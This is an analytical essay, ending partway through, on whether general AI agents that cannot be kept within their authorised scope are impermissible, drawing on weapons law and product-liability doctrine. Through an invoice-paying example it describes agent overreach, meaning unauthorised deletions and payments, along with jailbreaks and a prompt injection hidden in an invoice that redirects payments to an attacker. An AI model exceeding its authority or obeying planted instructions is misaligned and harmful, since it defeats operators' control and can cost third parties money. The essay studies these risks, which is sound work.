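# Is an AI system that cannot be kept to its task defective in itself?

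## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using other software, for example to open files, fill in web forms or send payments. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced guidance with five partner agencies and noted that agents increasingly operate in mission-critical settings. This raises the moral question of whether an organisation that means no harm may deploy an agent it cannot reliably keep to its task.

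The law of war forbids some weapons outright, whatever the user intends, because nobody can aim them at a lawful target or limit their effects. If the same reasoning covers AI agents that cannot be kept to their task, an organisation with good aims and careful procedures may still do wrong by switching one on. This test is stricter than asking how careful the organisation had been and how much good the agent does, which is what most people would ask first.

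### General models in narrow jobs

A *general AI system* is a model that can do many kinds of work, though whoever deploys it may put it to a narrower use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. It also distinguishes a model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which joins one or more models to other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter. An organisation can therefore change a system a good deal without changing the model inside it.

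The word *agent* is older than language models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, updating its record of the current state, choosing an action, carrying it out and adjusting to the result. This definition excludes a fixed automation script, which runs the same steps whatever happens, and a chatbot answering a single question.

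In current products, a language model chooses the agent's next step. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes how this works. A control program called the harness sends the model the user's request and a record of every step so far. The model's output names the next *tool*, which is any function the model can call in this way. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. Some tools only fetch information, such as the text of an email, while others change something in the world, for example by making a bank transfer.

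The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the system and sets its task. A *third party* is anyone affected by the system who neither deployed it nor agreed to its use. Operators often run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach, for instance by blocking internet access or opening only one folder.

Operators now often give a narrow job to a general model, mostly for economic reasons. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 agents in live or pilot use. One agent had the narrow job of preparing clinicians' requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing the medical necessity and identifying the risks, in that order. Of the 20 teams, 17 used proprietary models, typically the most capable they could get, and 14 used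 a model without further training. Two teams said that general models already met their needs. Others objected that further training takes a lot of effort and would have to be repeated when the model's version changed. The price of a powerful model did not deter them, since it was negligible beside the wages of a doctor or a senior engineer. The researchers began with teams in their own professional network and finished in November 2025, so the shares are only a rough guide to current practice, though the reasons are easier to generalise.

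In a parallel survey, Pan and colleagues found that 68 per cent of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many working agents therefore have more than the "little to no human oversight" that Bengio and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include in their definitions. These agents still run the loop, and the moral question applies to them too.

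### What an agent's scope consists of

An agent's *scope* is the set of tasks, tools and targets that its operator has authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, take the idea from the law of agency, which requires someone who acts for another to stay within the authority they were given. Conventional software sets such limits in code, with access rules that either allow an account to open a file or refuse it. An agent gets much of its authority in ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous and depend on context.

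A task is what the agent is to get done, and a tool is something it may use to do it. An agent may have more tools available than it is authorised to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach, including its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. The action space depends on how someone has set the agent up, and it does not determine what the agent may do. As Zhang and colleagues put it, an agent's ability to delete files in a workspace does not give it permission to delete them.

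Targets are the people, accounts, machines or records on which the agent may act. Their importance is clearest in penetration testing, where a client pays specialists to attack its own computers to find weak points. Caldwell and Harley (2026) point out in *ScopeBench* that a single action against a system outside the agreed list can breach the client's engagement boundary. Such an attack is an intrusion even if it uses the same technique the client paid for on a listed system.

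Zhang and colleagues define scope precisely so that they can test for breaches of it. They write an authorisation contract as *A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*), where *I* is the instruction in plain language, *C* is a set of completion criteria, and *O* is a set of actions outside the assignment. A run of the agent completes the task if it satisfies at least one criterion in *C*, and it is out of authorisation if it includes at least one action in *O*. The two verdicts are independent, so an agent can complete the task and exceed its scope in the same run.

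Zhang and colleagues open with an example in which a user asks an agent which messages in an inbox could be removed. The agent returns a sensible list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. The user loses nothing of value, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as a breach because the user had asked for suggestions and kept the decision. Loss of scope can therefore occur without harm, and anyone who argues that deploying agents is wrong has to say which of the two the argument relies on.

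The contract is a tool for researchers, who can fill in *O* from cases where an agent has already gone too far. An operator with a new agent has no such cases to draw on. Users rarely say which actions are off limits (*Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026), so the agent has to infer the limits from context.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a company deploys an agent to handle its suppliers' bills. The agent has tools to read one mailbox, write to the company's ledger and send payments through the company's bank. Its task is to record each genuine invoice and pay it when it falls due. Its permitted targets are that mailbox, that ledger and the bank accounts of suppliers on a list that the finance manager keeps. The company is the operator. Suppliers who never agreed to deal with an agent are third parties, as are people whose personal details pass through the mailbox.

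Products close to this already exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox, extracts the details from PDF invoices, identifies the vendor and drafts an entry for the accounts. It does not pay anyone. If it creates a record for a new vendor, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because accountants usually confirm a new vendor's bank details by telephone. Within those limits, the model chooses each step based on what is on the page, and when the accounting software rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and try a different input. This flexibility is much of the reason for using an agent instead of a script, which would stop at the error.

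Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reported that three other firms, BILL, Visa and Billtrust, had begun a live trial of agents that start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' own websites. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, argues that the main risk of finance agents is their authority, not that they invent facts. A single agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments holds powers that companies ordinarily divide among several employees so that none can steal alone.

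### Three ways of leaving scope

*Overreach* occurs when an agent acts outside the scope without an attacker prompting it. For example, an invoice arrives from a firm that is not on the list, due today, with a penalty for late payment. The agent adds the firm to the list and pays. Nobody has deceived it, and the step serves the goal of paying bills on time. *Overeager Coding Agents* classes this as a failure of authorisation, because a capable agent may complete its task through steps that make sense for the goal but that the user never authorised.

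An agent can also overreach by looking at something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call, from data overreach, such as reading a person's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The invoice agent would commit data overreach if it searched payroll emails to settle a query about a contractor's bill. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds the term "task overreach" for cases where an agent acts on people or matters that the request did not cover. Overreach is different from plain error, in which an agent does its own job badly, for example by misreading a figure and overpaying a listed supplier.

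A *jailbreak* is input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. Suppose an employee in the accounts department, who can type questions to the invoice agent, tells it that the auditors have ordered a fraud drill requiring a payment to a certain account, which is the employee's own. The jailbreak works if the agent makes the payment. The employee could also ask for something unrelated to invoices, such as an email in the bank's name that asks customers for their passwords. A general model is able to write that email, unlike a program built only to process invoices, so the operator has to rely on the model's training, or on a filter around it, to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues define jailbreaking a little more narrowly, as the use of prompts that bypass safeguards to obtain harmful content, but an agent's actions may be harmful too.

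In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a case much like the running example, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an ordinary-looking invoice. The AI assistant then replaces the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's, so the payment goes to the attacker under a trusted vendor's name. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, attributes the weakness to the fact that generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel, which lets anyone who controls the data issue instructions. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from attacks that the model's own user types in. In the indirect kind, the attacker is an outsider and the user is often the victim.

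The operator can blame a jailbreak or a prompt injection on someone who set out to misuse the agent, but has nobody else to blame for overreach.

### The argument in numbered form

*Confinement* means keeping a system within its scope, whether by training the model or by setting limits from outside, such as a sandbox or restricted permissions.

1. It is wrong to use a means that one cannot direct at its legitimate object, or whose effects one cannot limit, whatever one intends.
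2. An agent that its operator cannot reliably confine to its scope is such a means.
3. Operators cannot reliably confine general AI agents to their scope, and this is due to what these agents are.
4. So deploying general AI agents is impermissible.

No single published work makes the whole argument. The first premise generalises a rule about weapons, the third draws on computer security and the testing of agents, and the second, which connects them, is a reconstruction.

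To establish premise 1, a defender has to show that the reason for the weapons rule also applies outside war, to means that are not built to kill, and that good intentions do not excuse the user. Civil law is the obvious place to look for a peacetime counterpart to the rule, because it also treats some products and activities as dangerous in themselves.

Premise 2 rests on an analogy with a weapon that nobody can aim. The invoice agent's legitimate object is the payment of listed suppliers, and an agent that pays someone else has, in a sense, hit the wrong target. But employees exceed their instructions too, and few people conclude that hiring is wrong. A defender needs to explain why an unconfined agent is more like such a weapon than like a fallible clerk. The explanation needs a threshold for "reliably" and an account of who bears the damage. If the agent only wasted the company's own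 money, the company would have accepted that risk for itself, and a rule that exists to protect other people would not obviously apply.

Premise 3 makes two claims. The empirical one is that agents leave their scope too often despite training and outside limits. The causal one is that the fault lies in the agents' design or in the kind of thing they are, since a fault in one copy, or a careless set-up, would call for repair and not for a ban. Either claim could be about the model alone or the whole system. If the invoice agent loses its payment tool, the model is as open to planted instructions as before, but the agent can no longer send money to a thief. Premise 3 could therefore be true of the model but not of the system the company deploys.

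The conclusion follows only if deploying an agent counts as using it, even when the operator is asleep while it works. It also covers only agents for which the premises hold. If premise 3 held for agents that can make payments but not for agents that can only draft entries for a person to check, the argument would apply only to the first kind.

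## Weapons that are unlawful whatever the user intends

The rule behind premise 1 comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack. Point (a) covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective. Point (b) covers attacks with a weapon or tactic that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Point (c) covers attacks with a weapon or tactic "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". In each case the attack must also be "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction". An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Tanks and munitions factories are typical.

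States outside the treaty are still subject to customary law, the practices that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of that law in 2005. Rule 12 of the study, *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, repeats the three points almost word for word, and the ICRC found no official practice that contradicts it. Rule 71 states that "the use of weapons which are by nature indiscriminate is ...". The conference that drew up the Protocol adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that paragraph 4 was so complex that it could hamper a country defending itself against an invader, but entered no reservation to the article when it later ratified the treaty. The United States and Israel have never joined the Protocol, but according to *Precision Air Warfare and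 the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013), both accept that its core rules on targeting broadly reflect customary law.

### Aiming and effects

Points (b) and (c) describe different faults, and a weapon may have one without the other. Point (b) concerns aiming, and the standard example is the V-2, the long-range rocket Germany fired in the Second World War. Markham and Schmitt write that the rocket was guided too poorly to hit a particular military objective, even one as large as a base, except by luck.

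Biological weapons illustrate point (c), the effects limb. An army may be able to drop infected material precisely on an enemy barracks, but the disease then spreads to whoever is nearby, and the army cannot contain it.

The effects limb is harder to apply because it refers to limits that the law "requires" without listing them. The ICRC acknowledges this gap and relies on practice, in which states have had in mind effects that nobody can control in time and space. Its commentary on Rule 12 traces the ban on indiscriminate weapons to the aiming limb alone. Later ICRC papers apply the ban to weapons that fail either limb, as does *Weapons Law as It Applies to Nuclear Weapons* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021).

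An AI agent could also fail in either way. The invoice agent would fail on aim if it paid a stranger. It would fail on effects if it changed the right database entry, but other firms' systems automatically copied the change to places where the operator could not undo it.

### The weapon and the attack

A pilot who drops bombs blindly over enemy territory makes an indiscriminate attack, although the bombs themselves may be lawful. Markham and Schmitt also give the examples of an attack based on patently unreliable information and of using a weapon from so high up, or in such bad weather, that it becomes highly inaccurate. In each case, the weapon could have hit a lawful target if someone had used it differently. Points (b) and (c) also provide a basis for judging the weapon itself. According to Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, these points focus on "the lawfulness of the weapon as such",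 whatever happens in a particular attack.

If an attack is unlawful because the crew flew too high, the same crew may lawfully fly the same mission the next day at a lower altitude. But no crew may use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. A state is therefore supposed to conduct a legal review of a weapon before adopting it, while commanders judge each attack as it comes.

The user's state of mind matters in judging an attack, but not in judging a weapon, and points (b) and (c) do not mention it. Markham and Schmitt note that someone who breaks the rule with a lawful weapon has typically shown reckless disregard for civilians. The legal texts do not explain why intent is irrelevant to judging the weapon, but the reason is easy to reconstruct. Good intentions ordinarily protect civilians through aiming. A gunner who means to hit a depot points the gun at it, and the shell goes there.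 A V-2 crew hoping to hit a barracks would fire the same rocket in the same direction as a crew hoping to hit the houses next to it, and their hopes would not affect where it fell. With a biological weapon, the attacker's intention may determine where the infection starts, but it has no effect on how far the infection spreads.

The law is much more lenient about harm from a weapon that the user can aim. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker may hit a munitions factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, provided that their deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Rosalyn Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, argued that the law has never treated collateral injury from conventional weapons as intended, so long as the attack is proportionate. She was answering the objection that anyone who knowingly kills civilians must intend to do so.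 Premise 1 therefore needs the further claim that proportionality cannot excuse foreseen harm when the user is unable to direct the weapon.

### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

Higgins was writing in the most prominent case on the subject. In 1994 the UN General Assembly had asked the UN's highest court, the International Court of Justice, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered in an advisory opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), which has authority but does not bind states as a judgment would. It reasoned that states must never make civilians the object of attack and consequently must never use weapons that are "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". The Court called these fundamental rules "intransgressible" and held that they bind every state, whichever treaties it has ratified.

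The rule was hard to apply to nuclear weapons. Some states argued that the blast, heat and radiation from a nuclear explosion are largely uncontrollable, so nobody could ever use such a weapon lawfully. The United Kingdom replied that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. The Court endorsed neither position. It observed that the states defending limited use had not described the precise circumstances that would justify such use, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law's requirements, but could not conclude with certainty that their use would be unlawful in every circumstance.

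The International Court of Justice therefore held that the use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but left open the extreme case in which a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this holding, and the President's casting vote decided it. The seven who voted against it held different views. Three of them also voted against the Court's finding that international law contains no universal ban on nuclear weapons, which suggests they thought the holding too permissive.

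Higgins also complained that the Court had listed the principles of the law of war without applying them, and had left unclear whether "generally" referred to the number of cases or to different types of nuclear weapon. She observed that lawyers had never settled the test for an indiscriminate weapon. On one reading, which she traced to a 1973 report by experts for the ICRC, a weapon is indiscriminate if, as armies commonly use it, it strikes civilians and combatants alike. On the other, from a 1974 conference of government experts in Lucerne, a weapon is indiscriminate if a user cannot employ it "with sufficient or with predictable accuracy against the chosen target".

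Higgins thought she could reach a conclusion without choosing between the two readings. On either one, a weapon is unlawful in itself if its user cannot target it only at a military objective, even allowing for some collateral harm. But "nuclear weapon" covers many devices with different effects, and each would need its own assessment. She would have found the whole class unlawful only if no use of any type, anywhere, could comply with the law.

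Her point about classes also applies to "general AI agents", since that name covers systems with very different tools. Premise 3 makes a claim about all of these systems.

### The broad test and the narrow test

The disagreement that Higgins described is still open. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, requires that users be able to comply with the law "in all of the normal or expected circumstances" in which they employ the weapon. This is the *broad test*, so called because more weapons fail it. It depends on a description of the weapon's *normal use*, meaning the circumstances in which people expect to use it.

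Under the *narrow test*, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it discriminately in any circumstances. Higgins's remark about a class of weapon that could never comply is close to this test, as is the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which calls a weapon "inherently indiscriminate" only if nobody can use it in accordance with the principles of distinction and proportionality. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, applied this approach to autonomous weapons in 2013 and argued that a system unable to tell civilians from soldiers could still lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert, or warships far from any shipping route. Using it on a road with both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful.

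Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg do not choose between the two tests, but they say that a state reviewing a weapon should consider the generic circumstances of its intended use and the kinds of target it is likely to engage. This counts against relying on a purely hypothetical desert, although it does not require the weapon to pass in every expected setting.

A good argument for the narrow test is that finding a weapon indiscriminate by nature bans it for every user, including those with a lawful use for it, even though a separate rule already prohibits unlawful uses. But almost any weapon could be used on an empty plain without harming civilians. If one such use is enough to pass the test, the rule on weapons forbids almost nothing.

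The broad test avoids this result but can condemn too much. The ICRC (2020) notes that many of today's artillery, mortar and rocket-launcher systems are difficult to direct at a specific objective in a populated area, particularly with unguided ammunition. Because fighting in cities is now normal, a strict reader of the broad test could infer that much ordinary artillery is indiscriminate by nature, which few states would accept. The ICRC presents the problem as one of using these weapons in populated areas. A state can also influence the test's outcome by restricting a weapon's use. If soldiers follow orders not to use it in cities, cities are no longer part of its normal use.

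Whether premise 2 holds depends largely on which test is used. An agent that behaves well inside a mock company with imaginary suppliers has at least one harmless use, which would be enough to clear it under the narrow test. The result of the broad test depends on how the agent behaves in ordinary deployment, where an accounts department receives emails from strangers and misleading invoices.

### Rockets, mines and cluster munitions

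Lawyers chose the V-2 rocket as their example of an unlawful weapon because it could not hit what its crew aimed at. The number of victims evidently does not explain the choice. German rockets killed 2,754 civilians in Great Britain and flying bombs, the pilotless V-1s, killed 6,184, according to the official history quoted in *Air War and the Law of War* (Parks, 1990). Ordinary bombing killed 51,509, nearly six times as many as the two together.

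The V-2 clearly fails the broad test, since Germany fired it at cities and no crew could have aimed it at a particular dockyard or barracks within one. The result is less clear under the narrow test, because a V-2 fired at an army in an empty desert would endanger no civilians wherever it landed. Schmitt supplied the desert example, yet he and Markham treat the V-2 as the model of an indiscriminate weapon. These positions are compatible if the law distinguishes a failure to recognise civilians from a failure to hit the target. An autonomous system that cannot recognise civilians may still find and hit tanks, so it can be used where there are no civilians. A rocket that cannot hit a military base is no better at hitting a tank, and the absence of civilians only makes its misses harmless.

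Many AI agents have more in common with the autonomous system than with the V-2. They usually complete their task, but sometimes act on things they should have left alone. This weakens the V-2 analogy, although a defender can still argue from the broad test.

Accuracy is also a matter of degree, and legal standards for it have risen. For the American B-17 bomber of the same war, the "circular error probable", the radius within which half the bombs should fall, was about 3,300 feet. To be reasonably sure of destroying one small target, an air force would have had to send 1,500 aircraft with some 9,000 bombs. Markham and Schmitt believe that lawyers would now regard such inaccuracy as indiscriminate. By the time they wrote, a guidance kit costing $22,000 could bring the circular error probable below twenty feet for a bomb released fifteen miles away. They find it plausible that lawyers will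 one day treat unguided air-dropped weapons as unlawful in themselves. A weapon can therefore become indiscriminate "by nature" without changing, because better ones have appeared. Similarly, better means of confinement would make future AI agents easier to defend and older ones harder to defend.

Mines differ because the user never selects a victim. A mine explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close, so the ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A fenced and guarded minefield around a military base would pass the narrow test. Anti-personnel mines look much worse under the broad test, since armies have often laid them where civilians live and farm, and they stay active after the soldiers have gone. States made specific rules for mines rather than relying on the general rule. They first restricted mines, for example by limiting how often certain types may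 fail to disarm themselves, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

A cluster munition releases many small bombs over a wide area, and some lie unexploded until somebody disturbs them. An army could use it against an armoured column in open country with little immediate danger to civilians, but not against a town. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined cluster weapons in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired rockets at Zagreb in 1995. Markham and Schmitt cite the 2007 judgment as finding that firing unguided, high-dispersion rockets at a densely populated area was an indiscriminate attack. On that reading, the judgment concerns an attack and does not outlaw the weapon everywhere. A 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, but it binds only the states that have joined it.

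The general rule has thus rarely ended a weapon's use without a specific treaty. Opponents of premise 1 can say that the law is more cautious in practice than in principle. Defenders can reply that the treaties rest on the same reasoning as the rule. Markham and Schmitt attribute the old bans on biological and chemical weapons to the uncontrollable spread of their effects.

### Malware that spreads by itself

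Lawyers have already extended both limbs of the rule from munitions to software. Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, is a non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations by international experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought together. Under Rule 105, a means or method of cyber warfare is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

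The experts did not object to cyber weapons merely for being imprecise. On the aiming limb, they had in mind software whose user cannot predict whether it will strike a military computer or a protected one. Their example for the effects limb is malware that an attacker can place accurately on a military system, but that inevitably spreads into civilian networks and causes damage there that the attacker cannot control. They saw no breach where the attacker can limit the effects in the particular circumstances. This is close to the narrow test and would allow an attacker to release a dangerous worm inside a sealed military network.

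Malware can spread to civilian computers without breaking the effects limb. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and came to light in 2010, copied itself to a great many civilian computers but was built to harm one kind of industrial equipment. The experts concluded that malware of this type does not break the limb because it does no real damage to the civilian systems it passes through.

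This limits how far the law of war supports premise 1. Under Rule 105, the agent in Zhang and colleagues' inbox example would resemble Stuxnet on a civilian laptop, since both escape control without causing the harm the law addresses. Anyone arguing from the weapons rule has to show that straying agents also damage third parties.

### The ICRC's argument about opaque weapons

The position paper of October 2025 comes closer to general AI systems. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition does not require AI, and it covers some defensive guns that navies already use against incoming missiles.

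The ICRC starts from the fact that the person who activates such a weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably cannot tell when or where it will strike. Yet the law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful. Because the system selects its targets after activation, the user must make that judgement beforehand for every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the system is active.

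A judgement of this kind needs a reliable forecast, which the ICRC says depends on whether the target profile matches only military objectives, whether the sensor detects the right features, whether the software triggers correctly and whether the strike lands where it should. Some systems are so opaque that the user cannot understand, predict or explain their output. The ICRC argues that using one is "tantamount to blind firing". The user is not really directing the weapon at anything and has no control over its effects. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, because the opacity comes from its design and not from a commander's carelessness.

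The ICRC worries most about machine-learning weapons that continue to change after an attack has begun, and so may apply force in ways their users did not foresee, and about swarms whose members together behave in ways that nobody planned. A commander can describe a swarm's behaviour only in probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct the weapon or limit its effects. It says that such systems "would likely be indiscriminate by nature". The ICRC's March 2026 edition, also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, adds an executive summary with milder wording: the lack of control "potentially renders them indiscriminate by nature".

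One reply is that measured reliability can substitute for understanding. The ICRC's phrase "understand, predict or explain" groups abilities that a person can have separately. An engineer may be unable to explain why a neural network classifies a radar echo as a missile, but still know from thousands of trials how often the network is right. The use of probabilities cannot be the fault either, because the accuracy figures for the B-17 and for modern guided bombs are also probabilities.

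The ICRC responds that hacking, false signals and other enemy deceptions make these systems inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A failure rate from a test range is informative only if the battlefield resembles the range, and enemies try to make it different. Testing also loses its value if the software alters itself afterwards, because the weapon in the field is no longer the one that passed. This is a strong argument against self-changing weapons, but it is weaker against an opaque system that does not change, particularly if the testers included hostile conditions.

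The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons whose effects nobody can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, so it does not require complete understanding. The ICRC compares the knowledge required with a commander's need to know whether a guided bomb steers by laser or by satellite signal, because smoke can defeat laser guidance and false signals can defeat satellite guidance. A commander can know that without being able to follow every calculation inside the bomb. How much knowledge is sufficient for a neural network remains unsettled.

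The other reply is that a restricted setting can be enough. Schmitt and Thurnher's desert is a hypothetical example, and the ICRC's survey of military practice describes real ones. Armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, many are fixed in place, and nearly all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC does not condemn such weapons as a class, although it doubts that the restrictions address every concern.

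On this view, limits on where and when a weapon is used help to ensure that an attack is not indiscriminate if the user can forecast the weapon's behaviour, but they do not make a weapon that is unpredictable by design lawful. Supporters of the narrow test would disagree, because even an unpredictable weapon cannot harm civilians if none are within its reach. To this extent, the dispute about AI is the old dispute about the two tests. But the narrow test's supporters are relying on the weapon staying where there are no civilians, so their argument does not cover a mobile weapon that might leave the desert.

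These arguments concern weapons, and the ICRC's paper excludes even software that only helps commanders to decide. Applying them to the invoice agent is a reconstruction, and its best support is a similarity in the user's position. A company that switches on the invoice agent also authorises a range of future actions without choosing each one, and it relies on a model whose workings it cannot follow. But every strike by a weapon is an act of violence that must itself satisfy the law of war, whereas most of what the invoice agent does is harmless, and a mistaken payment can sometimes be recovered. The objection to "blind firing" is therefore much weaker for an agent whose mistakes usually result in a telephone call to the bank.

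### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, chiefly in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 the convention's members reaffirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons, and General Assembly resolutions repeated the point in 2023 and 2024. The expert group has also affirmed that human judgement is essential to using them lawfully. Seventy states said in a joint statement in 2022 that people need to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". None of these texts settles how predictable a weapon has to be.

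In 2023 the convention's members instructed the group to formulate elements of an instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so a state that opposes binding rules can block them.

When the ICRC reissued its paper in March 2026, it was still urging states to negotiate a binding treaty. It asked for bans on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use. Users would have to keep these weapons away from civilians and civilian objects, supervise them effectively and be able to switch them off in time.

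The ICRC regards the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons as a clarification of existing law. A sceptic could take the request for a treaty as a sign that the existing rule does not clearly cover these weapons. The history of mines gives that reading some support, because states restricted mines and then banned anti-personnel mines by treaty without first settling whether Article 51(4) already made them unlawful.

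## Products and activities that civil law treats as dangerous in themselves

Premise 1 extends the weapons rule to peacetime, where its nearest counterpart is the law of compensation for accidents. Under most of that law, people who injure others must pay only if they were negligent, meaning that they took less care than a reasonable person would have. But several rules don't require negligence, so a manufacturer or landowner who took every precaution may still have to pay.

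### Three kinds of defect

American courts rely heavily on the Restatements, summaries of state law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Section 402A of the second Restatement of torts (civil wrongs), published in 1965, makes a seller liable for injuries from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user, even if the seller has exercised "all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted the rule, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law casebook.

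The third Restatement, published in 1998, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, like a truck that leaves the factory with a cracked bolt. It has a *design defect* if the design itself is unsafe, in which case every copy has the same fault. It is defective for *failure to warn* if the seller did not give reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

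The difference between manufacturing and design defects decided a Texas case. Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a nearly new Ford pickup in 1999 and blamed its rear axle assembly. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The trial judge had let the jurors find a manufacturing defect based on any unreasonably dangerous condition, without deciding whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The jurors might have been faulting the design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

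The invoice agent would have a manufacturing defect if its vendor installed a corrupted copy that skipped the check against the supplier list. If an intact copy pays a thief because it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, every copy of that version has the same weakness. This looks like a design defect, although nobody designed the weakness. The Texas court wanted jurors to compare one truck with Ford's plan for all the trucks. On that approach, the plan for the agent is the trained model, and an intact copy matches it, although one could argue that every copy departs from the intended design because the developer wanted a model that ignores such instructions. The vendor would also have failed to warn if it knew of the weakness and did not tell its customers.

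### Two tests for a design

Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. The official comment on section 402A, reproduced in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, uses whiskey as an example. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, since everyone knows it does. Whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a toxic by-product of distilling, is unreasonably dangerous because the drinker has no reason to expect it.

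The consumer expectations test suits familiar products better than AI agents, because few buyers have settled expectations about agents. An agent notorious for paying the wrong people would also pass the test, since buyers would expect those errors. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half of US states have abandoned or restricted the test in favour of comparing risks and benefits.

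The third Restatement adopts that comparison, the *risk-utility test*. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Toke (1996) explains in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs* that an injured person must prove that the alternative was practical and affordable when the product was made or sold, and that it would have lowered the overall risk rather than moved it to other users. The injured person does not have to build a prototype, because an expert can describe the safer design to the court.

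The invoice agent could be made safer if ordinary code in the payment tool rejected any bank account not on the finance manager's list, or if the agent only drafted payments for a person to release. A vendor that offered neither would have trouble defending its product. But this would show that the vendor chose a bad design, and that a better one would remove the fault. If no safer design existed, a design defect claim would usually fail, because a fault that nobody could have designed out is not ordinarily a defect. The usual test for a design defect therefore gives little support to premise 3.

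The law on design defects also depends more on the manufacturer's care than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. Toke notes that courts and commentators often find no practical difference between strict liability and negligence in design cases, because both depend on whether the manufacturer's choice was reasonable. Liability regardless of care remains most firmly established for manufacturing defects, but those are flaws in particular units that depart from the intended design, so they don't support an argument that AI agents are defective in themselves.

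### Products not worth their danger, and dangerous products worth having

As an exception, the third Restatement lets a court hold the seller liable for a product with a *manifestly unreasonable design*, meaning one that is very dangerous and has little social value, even if no safer version was possible. Its example is an exploding novelty cigar. In 1994 Robert Habush, a lawyer for injured consumers, proposed an amendment for products so dangerous and so useless that "no rational adult, fully aware of the relevant facts" would choose them. The reporters who drafted the Restatement then added a comment along these lines.

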